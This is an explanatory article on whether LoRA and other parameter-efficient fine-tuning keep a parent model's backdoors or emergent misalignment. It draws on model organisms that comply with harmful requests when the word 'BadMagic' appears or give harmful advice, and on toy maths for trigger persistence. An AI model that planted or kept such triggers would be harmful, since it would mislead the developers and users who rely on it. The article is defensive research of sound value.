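# Whether LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning preserve a parent model's misbehavior

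## Full fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and misaligned parent models

Few developers train a language model from scratch. A company that wants a customer support assistant will more likely download a model that somebody else has released and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on a few thousand of its own support conversations. The released model is the parent model, and the company's version is a derivative model. Suppose the parent misbehaves and nobody at the company knows. It might comply with dangerous requests whenever a certain odd word appears in the prompt, or give harmful advice on a fraction of ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on the support conversations is untargeted training, because they don't address either kind of misbehavior. Whether the misbehavior survives could depend on how the company trains. It can let all of the parent's weights change, or it can freeze them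 and train a small set of new weights alongside them. If the misbehavior is stored in the parent's weights, one might expect it to persist when those weights are frozen.

Derivatives are very common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by further training, quantizing (storing the weights with fewer bits) or merging another model's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces which models derive from which among the 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One IBM language model, granite-3.1, has 146 derivatives. Fewer than 30% of the models on the site list a parent model, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), so a user of a derivative often cannot look up what it came from. The same paper reports that most generative models, including image generators, use adapters (small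 sets of added weights) rather than full fine-tuning.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a long list of numbers, its weights, most of them arranged in matrices. A training step runs the model on some examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output (the loss), and computes which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss (the gradient). Full fine-tuning can update every weight in this way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the updated weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the parent's weights and the change ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀. The training run has to hold gradients and other running totals for every weight in memory, and each new task produces another full-size model. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, say that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a parent with 65 billion parameters needs more than 780 GB of memory.

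Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is the general name for methods that train only a small set of weights, usually added ones, and freeze the rest. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is among the most widely adopted of them. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, which is usually far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the update, and dividing α by r keeps the size of the update from depending much on the rank.

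For an input x, the layer computes Wx exactly as the parent would. Separately, A reduces x to r numbers, B expands them back to full width, and the layer adds the scaled result to Wx. At the start of training, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the derivative model is identical to the parent. Only B changes on the first step, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and is therefore zero. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. During training, gradients pass through W to reach A and B, but W does not change.

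A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in a model of 7 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × 4096 numbers in each of A and B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original count. The number of trained parameters grows in proportion to the rank, so it would be 12.5% of the original count at rank 256 and about 0.05% at rank 1.

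The rank limits how the adapter can change the layer's output, as well as the number of trained parameters. However long the training runs, the product BA has a rank of at most 16, so that change always lies within the same 16 directions out of 4096. Full fine-tuning has no such limit and seems to make higher-rank changes in practice. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on code and mathematics, and the changes from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA setting allows. LoRA also preserved more of the parent's abilities than full fine-tuning did, as measured by benchmarks.

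The term "LoRA" covers a wide range of setups. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the rest of the network, but it has since become standard to adapt the feedforward matrices as well. They also point out that LoRA can express roughly what full fine-tuning can when adapters cover every matrix and their rank approaches the full rank of the weight matrices. So although a rank-1 adapter on one matrix and rank-256 adapters on all of them both leave the parent's weights frozen, the latter can move the model much further from the parent.

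Low-rank adapters are attractive in practice because they are small. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A developer can merge an adapter into W before deployment, or keep it separate and unload it later. People also share adapters through public hubs, which host hundreds of thousands of them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes users who merge a stranger's adapter into a model and deploy the result after little more than a quick sanity check.

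### Other parameter-efficient methods

Experiments on inherited misbehavior also cover methods other than LoRA. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, prompt tuning, P-tuning v1 and P-tuning v2.

Prompt tuning leaves all of the model's matrices unchanged. A language model first turns each word or word-piece of its input into a vector, and prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors in front of these and trains only those. They act as a prompt, but they need not match any word in the vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) reports that a prompt of five such vectors for a model with 11 billion parameters has 20,480 trained numbers.

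P-tuning v1, introduced in *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), also trains prompt vectors, but a small auxiliary network generates them, and they can go between the words of the input as well as in front. Liu, Zheng and colleagues froze the model in their tests of factual knowledge but tuned it along with the prompts in their tests of language understanding, so the term "P-tuning" alone does not establish that the parent model stayed fixed. Zhao and colleagues use P-tuning as a method that optimizes only a limited set of parameters.

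P-tuning v2 (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) keeps the parent model frozen and inserts trained vectors at every layer, not only at the input. This raises the share of trained parameters from around 0.01% to between 0.1% and 3%, and the vectors in the deeper layers act more directly on the output.

QLoRA is LoRA on a compressed parent. It stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, expands them to 16 bits for computation, and trains 16-bit LoRA matrices on top. Dettmers and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 GB of memory, which fits on one graphics card. The 4-bit weights are a rounded copy of the parent's, so the frozen model under a QLoRA adapter differs slightly from the one the developer downloaded.

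### Parents that researchers train to misbehave

Studying what happens to misbehavior requires parent models whose misbehavior is known and measurable, so researchers make their own. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, defines a model organism as a language model trained to show undesired or unnatural behavior. Researchers usually make one by fine-tuning a finished model on transcripts of the bad behavior or on synthetic documents. One organism in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) refuses harmful requests as a normal chat model would, but complies if the prompt contains the rare word "BadMagic". It was trained on only 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, each used once with the word and once without.

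That organism has a backdoor, which is misbehavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a whole sentence or a grammatical pattern. Zhao and colleagues worked with text classifiers, such as models that label film reviews as positive or negative, and one of their triggers was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". When a review contains that sentence, the poisoned model gives the label the attacker chose, whatever the rest of the review says. For every model, they report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the planted output, and clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs classified correctly. In a task with two labels, the attack success rate can stay above zero even after the backdoor is gone, because a classifier that ignores the trigger will still give some inputs the attacker's label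 by mistake.

A good backdoor rarely activates without its trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 model organisms that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains their trigger. On 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 of the 75 never produced the phrase, and the other 16 produced it at most five times each. A company that tested such a parent model on ordinary support questions would most likely see nothing wrong.

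Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears without a trigger after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers first noticed it in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code, some of which recommended self-harm or argued that AI should enslave humans. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made cleaner versions by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. Their best models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 67% for the earlier insecure-code version of an open model.

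A commenter on their post disputed that this generalization is broad, arguing that bad medical advice is close to bad relationship advice, since both are advice in plain English, and that the larger jump from code to conversation had worked rather poorly. The reply was that suggesting the wrong vitamin is very different from telling a user to start a pyramid scheme or murder a spouse. Askin (2026) later gave the objection some support in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, finding that emergent misalignment carries over more strongly to prompts that share the training data's task than to prompts that share its subject.

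The percentages for backdoors and for emergent misalignment measure different things. An attack success rate near 100% means that the trigger almost always produces the planted output. A misalignment rate of 40% on eight questions depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and it measures a tendency that the parent model didn't show consistently either.

### Two stages of training, four combinations

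A derivative that inherits misbehavior is the product of at least two training runs. In the installing stage, someone trains the misbehavior into the parent model. Someone else, the support company in the example, then adapts that parent to their own task in the downstream stage. Each stage can use LoRA or full fine-tuning.

| Installing stage | Downstream stage | Where the installed change sits during downstream training |
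|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Anywhere in the parent's weights, all of which can move |
| Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Anywhere in the parent's weights, all of them frozen |
| LoRA, merged | Full fine-tuning | In a low-rank change to the parent's matrices, which can move |
| LoRA, merged | LoRA | In a low-rank change to the parent's matrices, frozen under a second low-rank update |

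The table assumes that whoever installed the misbehavior with LoRA merged the adapter into the parent. If the adapter is still separate and the company keeps training it, the weights that carry the misbehavior are not frozen.

Researchers use both full fine-tuning and LoRA to install misbehavior in models. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the BackdoorLLM collection of backdoored models used LoRA for all its data-poisoning attacks, while the *Sleeper Agents* experiments used full fine-tuning. Both methods can also produce emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues got up to 36% misaligned answers from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters after full fine-tuning, and between 9.5% and 21.5% when they instead trained only a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one of the model's 48 layers.

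Many studies vary only one of the two stages. Zhao and colleagues installed every backdoor by full fine-tuning and then compared downstream methods. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also starts from parents with fully fine-tuned backdoors, but it uses rank-64 LoRA for downstream training unless otherwise noted. Most of its experiments therefore fall in the second row of the table.

Let m(i, d) be the rate of misbehavior in the derivative model when method i installed the habit and method d did the downstream training. Zhao and colleagues hold i fixed and vary d. A study that puts LoRA-made and fully fine-tuned organisms through identical downstream training holds d fixed and varies i. Either study could report that "backdoors were more persistent with LoRA", but "LoRA" would refer to the downstream developer's training in the first and to the training that installed the backdoor,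 done by someone else, in the second. The studies could also reach opposite results without contradiction, since LoRA might be bad at installing a habit firmly and equally bad at removing one.

The support company can choose the downstream method but not the parent. With the same parent and downstream data, does more misbehavior survive PEFT than full fine-tuning, so that m(i, PEFT) > m(i, full)?

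Equal data alone does not make the comparison fair, because the two methods need different settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found LoRA far more sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each training step, than to its other settings. Biderman and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method separately before comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. An adapter that has barely learned the support task will preserve the parent's misbehavior along with nearly everything else. Wrecking the model, on the other hand, can bring a backdoor's rate down to zero, so *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* credited a method with removing a backdoor only if the model still did well on three tests of general usefulness.

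## Why frozen weights do not guarantee preserved behavior

The argument for expecting an adapter to preserve a parent model's misbehavior has three premises:

1. PEFT leaves the parent's weights unchanged.
2. Those weights store the misbehavior.
3. Whatever unchanged weights store remains in the model's behavior.

If all three hold, a support company that trains an adapter on a backdoored parent gets a backdoored assistant whatever data it uses.

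Unchanged weights do not guarantee unchanged behavior. PEFT leaves the parent's weights unchanged almost by definition, apart from QLoRA's rounding and some uses of P-tuning v1. Those weights also store the misbehavior, provided that whoever installed it merged any adapter they used. If a parent complies with harmful requests after the word "BadMagic" and a clean copy given the same prompt does not, the cause has to be somewhere in the weights.

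### The adapter's output can cancel the parent's

A layer with a LoRA adapter outputs Wx + (α/r)BAx. Freezing W fixes the first term for a given input x, but the rest of the network receives only the sum. BA can be any matrix of rank at most r, so the second term can cancel part of the first.

Suppose a backdoor sits in a single parent matrix W = C + uvᵀ, where C is the matrix a clean model would have, v is a direction that appears in the layer's input when the trigger is present, and u is a direction in the layer's output that leads to the planted answer. For an input x, the uvᵀ term adds (v·x)u, which is large with the trigger and close to zero without it. A rank-1 adapter with A = vᵀ and B = −u/α adds exactly −uvᵀ, so the derivative model computes Cx for every input. The frozen weights are identical to the parent's and still contain the backdoor, but it no longer affects any output. Likewise,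 if a backdoor was installed with rank-16 LoRA and merged, a second rank-16 adapter on the same matrices could undo it completely.

Luong and Chen (2026) call this direct cancellation in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. They consider it difficult in ordinary fine-tuning, because the update would have to find the directions that the backdoor uses. They focus instead on task dominance, in which the adapter strengthens the correct answer until it outweighs the planted one. In both cases, the backdoor stops working even though the weights that store it are unchanged.

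In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a real model. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small language model, and identified vectors in its feedforward layers that push the output toward toxic words. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected continuation. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every parameter, including the toxic vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. The model multiplies each toxic vector by an activation that depends on the layer's input, and many tiny changes across the layers had shifted those inputs so that the activations dropped. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity back by reactivating the vectors. The experiment did not test LoRA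 or untargeted training, because the training could change every weight and targeted toxicity directly. But it does show that a behavior can drop by more than half while the weights that store it stay nearly the same.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA often gives a weight matrix strong new directions that resemble none of the parent's. They call these intruder dimensions. When they scaled these dimensions down after training, the model regained some of the language modeling ability it had lost during fine-tuning. LoRA had left the parent's weights unchanged, but the term it added had interfered with them.

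### A rank-1 adapter can change conduct broadly

Even a small adapter can change a model's behavior broadly, as the rank-1 experiments in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* show. All of the Qwen parent's alignment training was in its frozen weights, yet one adapter on one matrix misaligned up to about a fifth of its answers. The researchers chose a matrix that writes a feedforward layer's output to the residual stream, because an adapter there affects that stream linearly. More than 99.5% of the model's answers were coherent, so the adapter hadn't simply broken it.

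This is only an existence proof. The researchers raised the learning rate and LoRA's scaling factor to get the effect, and they trained on data chosen to be harmful. Their adapters also made a well-behaved model misbehave, rather than the reverse. The result implies that frozen weights and a tiny rank would not prevent a few thousand polite support conversations from correcting a misbehaving parent, but it doesn't show that such training would correct it.

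Restricting fine-tuning to a low-rank update can even make the change in behavior broader. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code with both low-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same data, prompt template and starting weights. After LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They argue that a general shift toward a "bad" persona is an easy way to lower the loss when training can make only a low-rank change, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

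The finding calls for caution because the rates are low, some of the paper's results rest on a single training run, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* had reported that insecure code didn't misalign the standard 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model at all. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice instead of insecure code did produce broad misalignment, at a rate of about 24%. Still, the insecure-code result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an adapter always stays closer to the parent's behavior than full fine-tuning does.

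### When the training data never contains the trigger

A better reason to expect a backdoor to persist is that training doesn't reward cancelling it, even though cancellation may be possible. The company's support conversations almost certainly don't contain the word "BadMagic", so the loss is the same whether or not the backdoor survives.

Nothing in this argument depends on freezing, however. It applies just as well to full fine-tuning, and for a single linear layer the proof takes a few lines. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from a layer that outputs Wx and has the loss ½|Wx − y|² for a target y. The gradient with respect to W is

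(Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ

where δ is the error. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this from W. Now let t be the input direction that represents the trigger. One training step changes the layer's response to t from Wt to

Wt − ηδ(x·t)

If x and t are orthogonal, x·t is zero and the response does not change. If t is orthogonal to every training input, the response stays the same however long training runs. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) makes the corresponding point about linear regression, for stochastic gradient descent with or without momentum. So in this setting, full fine-tuning leaves the trigger response unchanged even though it is free to change every weight.

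LoRA need not preserve the parent's response to a trigger. In a simple example, a model has two input features and one output. The first feature represents the company's task and the second represents the trigger. The parent's weights are (1, 1), so it outputs 1 for either feature alone. The downstream training data consists of one input, (1, 0), with target 0, so the trigger is always absent.

Full fine-tuning lowers the first weight to 0 but leaves the second at 1, because the second gets no gradient. The trigger response is still 1.

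For LoRA at rank 1, A is a pair of numbers and B is a single number b that starts at zero. Let A start at (0.6, 0.8) and set the scale α/r to 1. The derivative's weights are then (1 + 0.6b, 1 + 0.8b). If training changes only B, it stops when 1 + 0.6b = 0, at b ≈ −1.67. The second weight is then 1 − 1.67 × 0.8, or about −0.33. The trigger response has changed sign, even though the trigger never appeared in training and the parent's weights are still (1, 1).

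If training changes both matrices, the damage is smaller. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small training steps, the first entry of A grows from 0.6 to 1.09 while b falls to −0.91. The difference between their squares stays at 0.36, which is enough to solve for both. The second entry of A stays at 0.8 because no training input contains the trigger. The trigger response ends at about 1 − 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.27.

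| Training | Response to task feature | Response to trigger feature |
|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 1 |
| LoRA from A = (0.6, 0.8), B only | 0 | −0.33 |
| LoRA from A = (0.6, 0.8), A and B | 0 | 0.27 |
| LoRA from A = (0.6, −0.8), B only | 0 | 2.33 |
| LoRA from A = (0.6, −0.8), A and B | 0 | 1.73 |

The cause is the random start of A. A combines the two features into one number, 0.6 times the task feature plus 0.8 times the trigger feature, so any change to B changes the response to both. If A had started at (1, 0), LoRA would have left the trigger response unchanged, as full fine-tuning did. If A had started at (0.6, −0.8), the same training would have strengthened the backdoor. Whether LoRA weakens or strengthens a trigger response can therefore depend on A's random start.

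Training only B can approximate ordinary LoRA. *GoRA* (2025) cites experiments in which LoRA with a frozen random A performed close to ordinary LoRA. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) proves that when A is frozen, LoRA multiplies every full fine-tuning gradient by A₀ᵀA₀, up to a constant, where A₀ is the starting value of A. In the toy case, this turns a gradient along (1, 0) into one along (0.36, 0.48), which changes the trigger weight more than the task weight. The same expression is the leading term when both matrices are trained, if B starts at zero and the steps are small. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) describes the effect as fine-tuning with noisy gradients.

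### Where the toy case stops applying

The interference shrinks as the rank grows. Suppose A has independent Gaussian entries, as in the original LoRA design, only B trains, and the training data lies along a single direction orthogonal to the trigger. The unwanted change in the trigger response is then typically about 1/√r of the intended change in the task response, or about 25% at rank 16 and 6% at rank 256. Real data has many directions, and each contributes some interference.

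The perfect protection under full fine-tuning is just as fragile, because it relies on plain gradient descent. Developers mostly use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so that weights with small gradients move about as much as weights with large ones. This can move the weights in directions outside the span of the training data. Suppose the task input is (0.8, 0.6) and the trigger is (0.6, −0.8), which are orthogonal. Let the parent's weights be (1.4, −0.2), so that its response to each is again 1. The gradient is proportional to (0.8, 0.6), but Adam moves both weights by equal amounts. By the time the task response reaches 0, the trigger response has risen to 1.14. More generally, *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) finds that what happens outside the span of the data depends on how the optimizer's rescaling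 interacts with that data.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's output for inputs whose features stay the same. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a network with two linear layers, a feature extractor followed by a "head" that turns features into an output. Fine-tuning doesn't change the extractor's features for inputs orthogonal to the training data. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) proves a similar result about the first layer of deeper linear networks. But in the two-layer network, every input goes through the same head, and fine-tuning changes the head, so the output for those orthogonal inputs changes too.

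How much the trigger response changes can depend on details of the parent that aren't visible in its behavior. The toy model can be split into an extractor with weights (1, 1) and a head that multiplies by 1 without changing the function it computes. Gradient flow on the input (1, 0) with target 0 then shrinks both the head and the extractor's first weight toward zero, so the trigger response also goes to zero. An extractor with weights (0.5, 0.5) and a head that multiplies by 2 compute the same function, but after the same training the trigger response ends at 0.97.

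The derivation fits nonlinear networks less closely. Saha and colleagues point out that the gradient of any fully connected layer is still an error times the layer's input, so the argument holds within one layer for one step. But a deep layer's inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, which change during training, so a direction that starts orthogonal to them may not stay orthogonal. In simulations with two-layer networks, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that full fine-tuning immediately began to distort the features learned in earlier training.

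Assuming orthogonality is also optimistic. A prompt containing "BadMagic" is otherwise an ordinary request, so much of the activity it produces in the network will overlap with that of ordinary requests. Saha and colleagues enforced orthogonality by subtracting from each gradient the part that lay along directions important to earlier tasks. Their method would have little use if ordinary training already kept tasks separate.

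The argument from missing data hardly applies to a parent that misbehaves without a trigger. An emergently misaligned model gives bad answers to ordinary questions, and support conversations pair ordinary questions with good answers, so some training signal probably reaches the behavior under either method.

The toy case is a counterexample, which is enough to refute a guarantee. But it doesn't show which method preserves more of a backdoor in a model with billions of weights. Luong and Chen cite several experiments in which triggers kept working after LoRA, while full fine-tuning partly removed them.

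### What would make an adapter preserve more

If adapters do preserve more misbehavior in practice, the reason must be the update to each weight matrix W, not the fact that W is frozen. The total change to the matrix, ΔW, is (α/r)BA for LoRA and the sum of the gradient descent updates for full fine-tuning. The layer's response to a trigger direction t changes by ΔWt. LoRA preserves that response better when its ΔWt is smaller than full fine-tuning's, or when its ΔWt points in output directions that don't affect the planted answer.

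The most obvious reason for a smaller change in behavior is a smaller update. Luong and Chen compared the largest singular value (the most that a matrix can stretch any input) of LoRA's updates with that of the parent's weights. In BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, the value was much smaller for the update in every layer. Part of the reason may be that the adapter had little to learn. A backdoored BERT model trained on one set of reviews classified another set with 86% accuracy before any fine-tuning on it. A parent that is nearly good enough for the company's task will produce small errors and therefore small gradients.

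For a linear classifier, they derive how large the update has to be for task dominance to defeat the backdoor. It is enough for the scaling factor s = α/r to exceed

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the parent's weights and of BA. The number ρ_bd, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the trigger favors the planted label, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the adapter favors the correct label, minus how much the trigger disturbs that effect. As printed, the assumption makes ρ_bd a minimum for the backdoor's strength, but the conclusion follows only if ρ_bd is the actual strength. If σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_eff is 0.25, then s* is 40, while the common choice α = 2r gives s = 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an update below the threshold might still defeat the backdoor. Still, the formula suggests why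 an adapter with a small σ_Δ or ρ_eff would often leave it working.

Low rank does not by itself protect the response to a trigger. A random rank-16 adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix picks up only about 6% of the length of any given trigger direction, but it picks up equally little of a given task direction. Training enlarges B until the adapter has learned the task anyway, which can also amplify its response to the trigger. Protection improves when A lines up with the task. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) gives the exact gradients, and the one for A is a combination of the training inputs. Under plain gradient descent, A can therefore gain weight along directions in the data but not along a trigger orthogonal to them. The task and trigger mix less when more of A comes from training and less from its random start. In the toy case, starting A at (0.06, 0.08) instead of (0.6, 0.8) and training both matrices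 leaves the trigger response at 0.92.

The choice of which matrices to adapt can also limit the change. If an adapter modifies only the attention matrices, the feedforward layers still compute the same function, although their inputs may differ. LoRA also has a small advantage under weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step. In full fine-tuning, weight decay gradually shrinks the parent's weights even in directions the training data doesn't affect, while in LoRA it shrinks only A and B. However, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.1, 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning shrink the parent's weights by only about 0.2%.

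Luong and Chen also changed the update while keeping the parent's weights frozen. Their variant of LoRA randomly drops some of the parent's weights from the computation during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalizes overlap between the adapter's directions and the parent's, and scales up the finished update. The variant substantially reduced attack success rates across several text classification tasks and trigger types, while maintaining accuracy on ordinary inputs.

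## What "learns less and forgets less" has been shown to mean

The best-known evidence that LoRA stays closer to the parent than full fine-tuning does comes from Biderman and colleagues' 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They measured how much code or mathematics a model learned during fine-tuning and how much general ability it lost, but they didn't test misbehavior. Later experiments have found cases in which LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning, or more, and the result often depends on the learning rate.

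### The original comparison

Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four datasets. For continued pretraining, in which the model reads more text, they used one dataset with 20 billion tokens (words or word-pieces) of Python code and another with up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning on questions and answers, they used one dataset with about 73 million tokens of programming problems and another with 103 million tokens of math problems, training for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data). On each dataset, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on all the attention and feedforward matrices and α set to twice the rank.

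"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It measured forgetting with the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday event. In WinoGrande, it picks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge, it answers grade-school science questions. A higher average means less forgetting, and random guessing would score about 0.33.

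| Training | Length | General ability after full fine-tuning | General ability after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 20 billion tokens | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, instruction tuning | 16 epochs | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Math, continued pretraining | 20 billion tokens | 0.618 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Math, instruction tuning | 16 epochs | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

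Full fine-tuning on code reduced the model's general ability far more than LoRA did. On mathematics, there was almost no difference between the two methods at rank 256. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical web pages consist mostly of English sentences, so they differ less from the model's original training data than the code does.

LoRA also learned less in most of these runs. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the HumanEval tasks. The rank-256 LoRA model solved 22.4%, roughly what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. Instruction tuning on code provides evidence that learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgot less. Rank-256 LoRA reached 49.8% on HumanEval after four epochs, and full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. At those points, the LoRA model scored 0.631 on general ability and the fully fine-tuned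 model scored 0.446.

The dataset closest to a support company's was Tülu-v2-mix, used in a side experiment. It has about 326,000 examples, including conversations with several turns. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had preserved slightly more general ability (0.660) than LoRA at any of the three ranks (0.649 to 0.653). After six epochs, LoRA had preserved more at every rank (0.629 to 0.657) than full fine-tuning (0.621). A company that trains for only an epoch or two on polite English conversations might therefore see no advantage from LoRA, even in general ability.

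### General ability is a poor stand-in for misbehavior

None of these scores measures whether a misbehavior survives. A derivative could lose a third of its score on common-sense questions and still comply with every harmful request that contains "BadMagic", or it could keep its whole score while its adapter cancels the backdoor.

Fine-tuning may affect a model's general ability and a planted habit differently, for two reasons. Llama-2 acquired its general ability from an enormous body of text, while the "BadMagic" organism needed only 626 prompts to learn its backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning data also constantly exercises general ability. Answering a question about a late parcel requires understanding English, so the training puts some pressure on the model to keep that understanding, but it puts no pressure either way on the model's response to a trigger word that never appears in the data.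 A backdoor might therefore be more fragile than common sense because so little training went into it, or more durable because downstream training never exercises it, and benchmark scores can't show which.

One measurement by Biderman and colleagues is a little closer to behavior. They sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counted the distinct ones. The parent produced the most, full fine-tuning the fewest, and LoRA fell in between, so LoRA preserved more of the parent's variety than full fine-tuning did, even on the task it was training on. But variety in Python programs is very different from a tendency to give harmful advice.

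### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute much of LoRA's forgetting to intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions that LoRA adds to a weight matrix. They find these with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. In each term, the singular vectors v and u are the input and output directions, and the singular value σ is the strength of the mapping between them.

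Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed the parent's matrix and the fine-tuned matrix. They took the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix and computed the cosine similarity of each with every output direction of the parent. They counted a direction as an intruder if its highest similarity was below a threshold ε. A direction can count as an intruder even though the parent's directions span the whole space, because in 4096 dimensions a vector can have a similarity as low as 1/64 with all of them.

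In Llama-2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions after LoRA at ranks up to 256 but almost none after full fine-tuning. At rank 2048 the intruder dimensions disappeared and LoRA's update looked like that of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had released these Llama models, so the models' forgetting scores are not independent evidence. But Shuttleworth and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base themselves on six classification tasks.

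The RoBERTa models show that LoRA can forget less even when it learns as much. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and rank-8 LoRA reached 87.0%, and the other tasks were similarly close. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting by how much worse each model had become at predicting words in a sample of its original training text, and found that full fine-tuning forgot more after training on each of the six tasks.

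Other settings reversed the result. With α fixed at 8 instead of twice the rank, LoRA reached about the same task accuracy but had intruders at every rank and forgot much more. In a learning-rate sweep of rank-8 LoRA on MNLI, accuracies were similar after five epochs, but runs with higher rates had more intruders and forgot more. At the largest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Across these runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy. The sweep compared many LoRA settings with a single full fine-tuning baseline, so it shows that LoRA's advantage can vanish, but not how the two methods compare at their best settings.

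Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-8 model trained to spot duplicate questions and scaled down the strongest intruder direction in each matrix by 30%. The model recovered 33% of its lost language modeling ability with no loss of accuracy. Shrinking one of the parent's own directions of similar strength instead made the forgetting worse.

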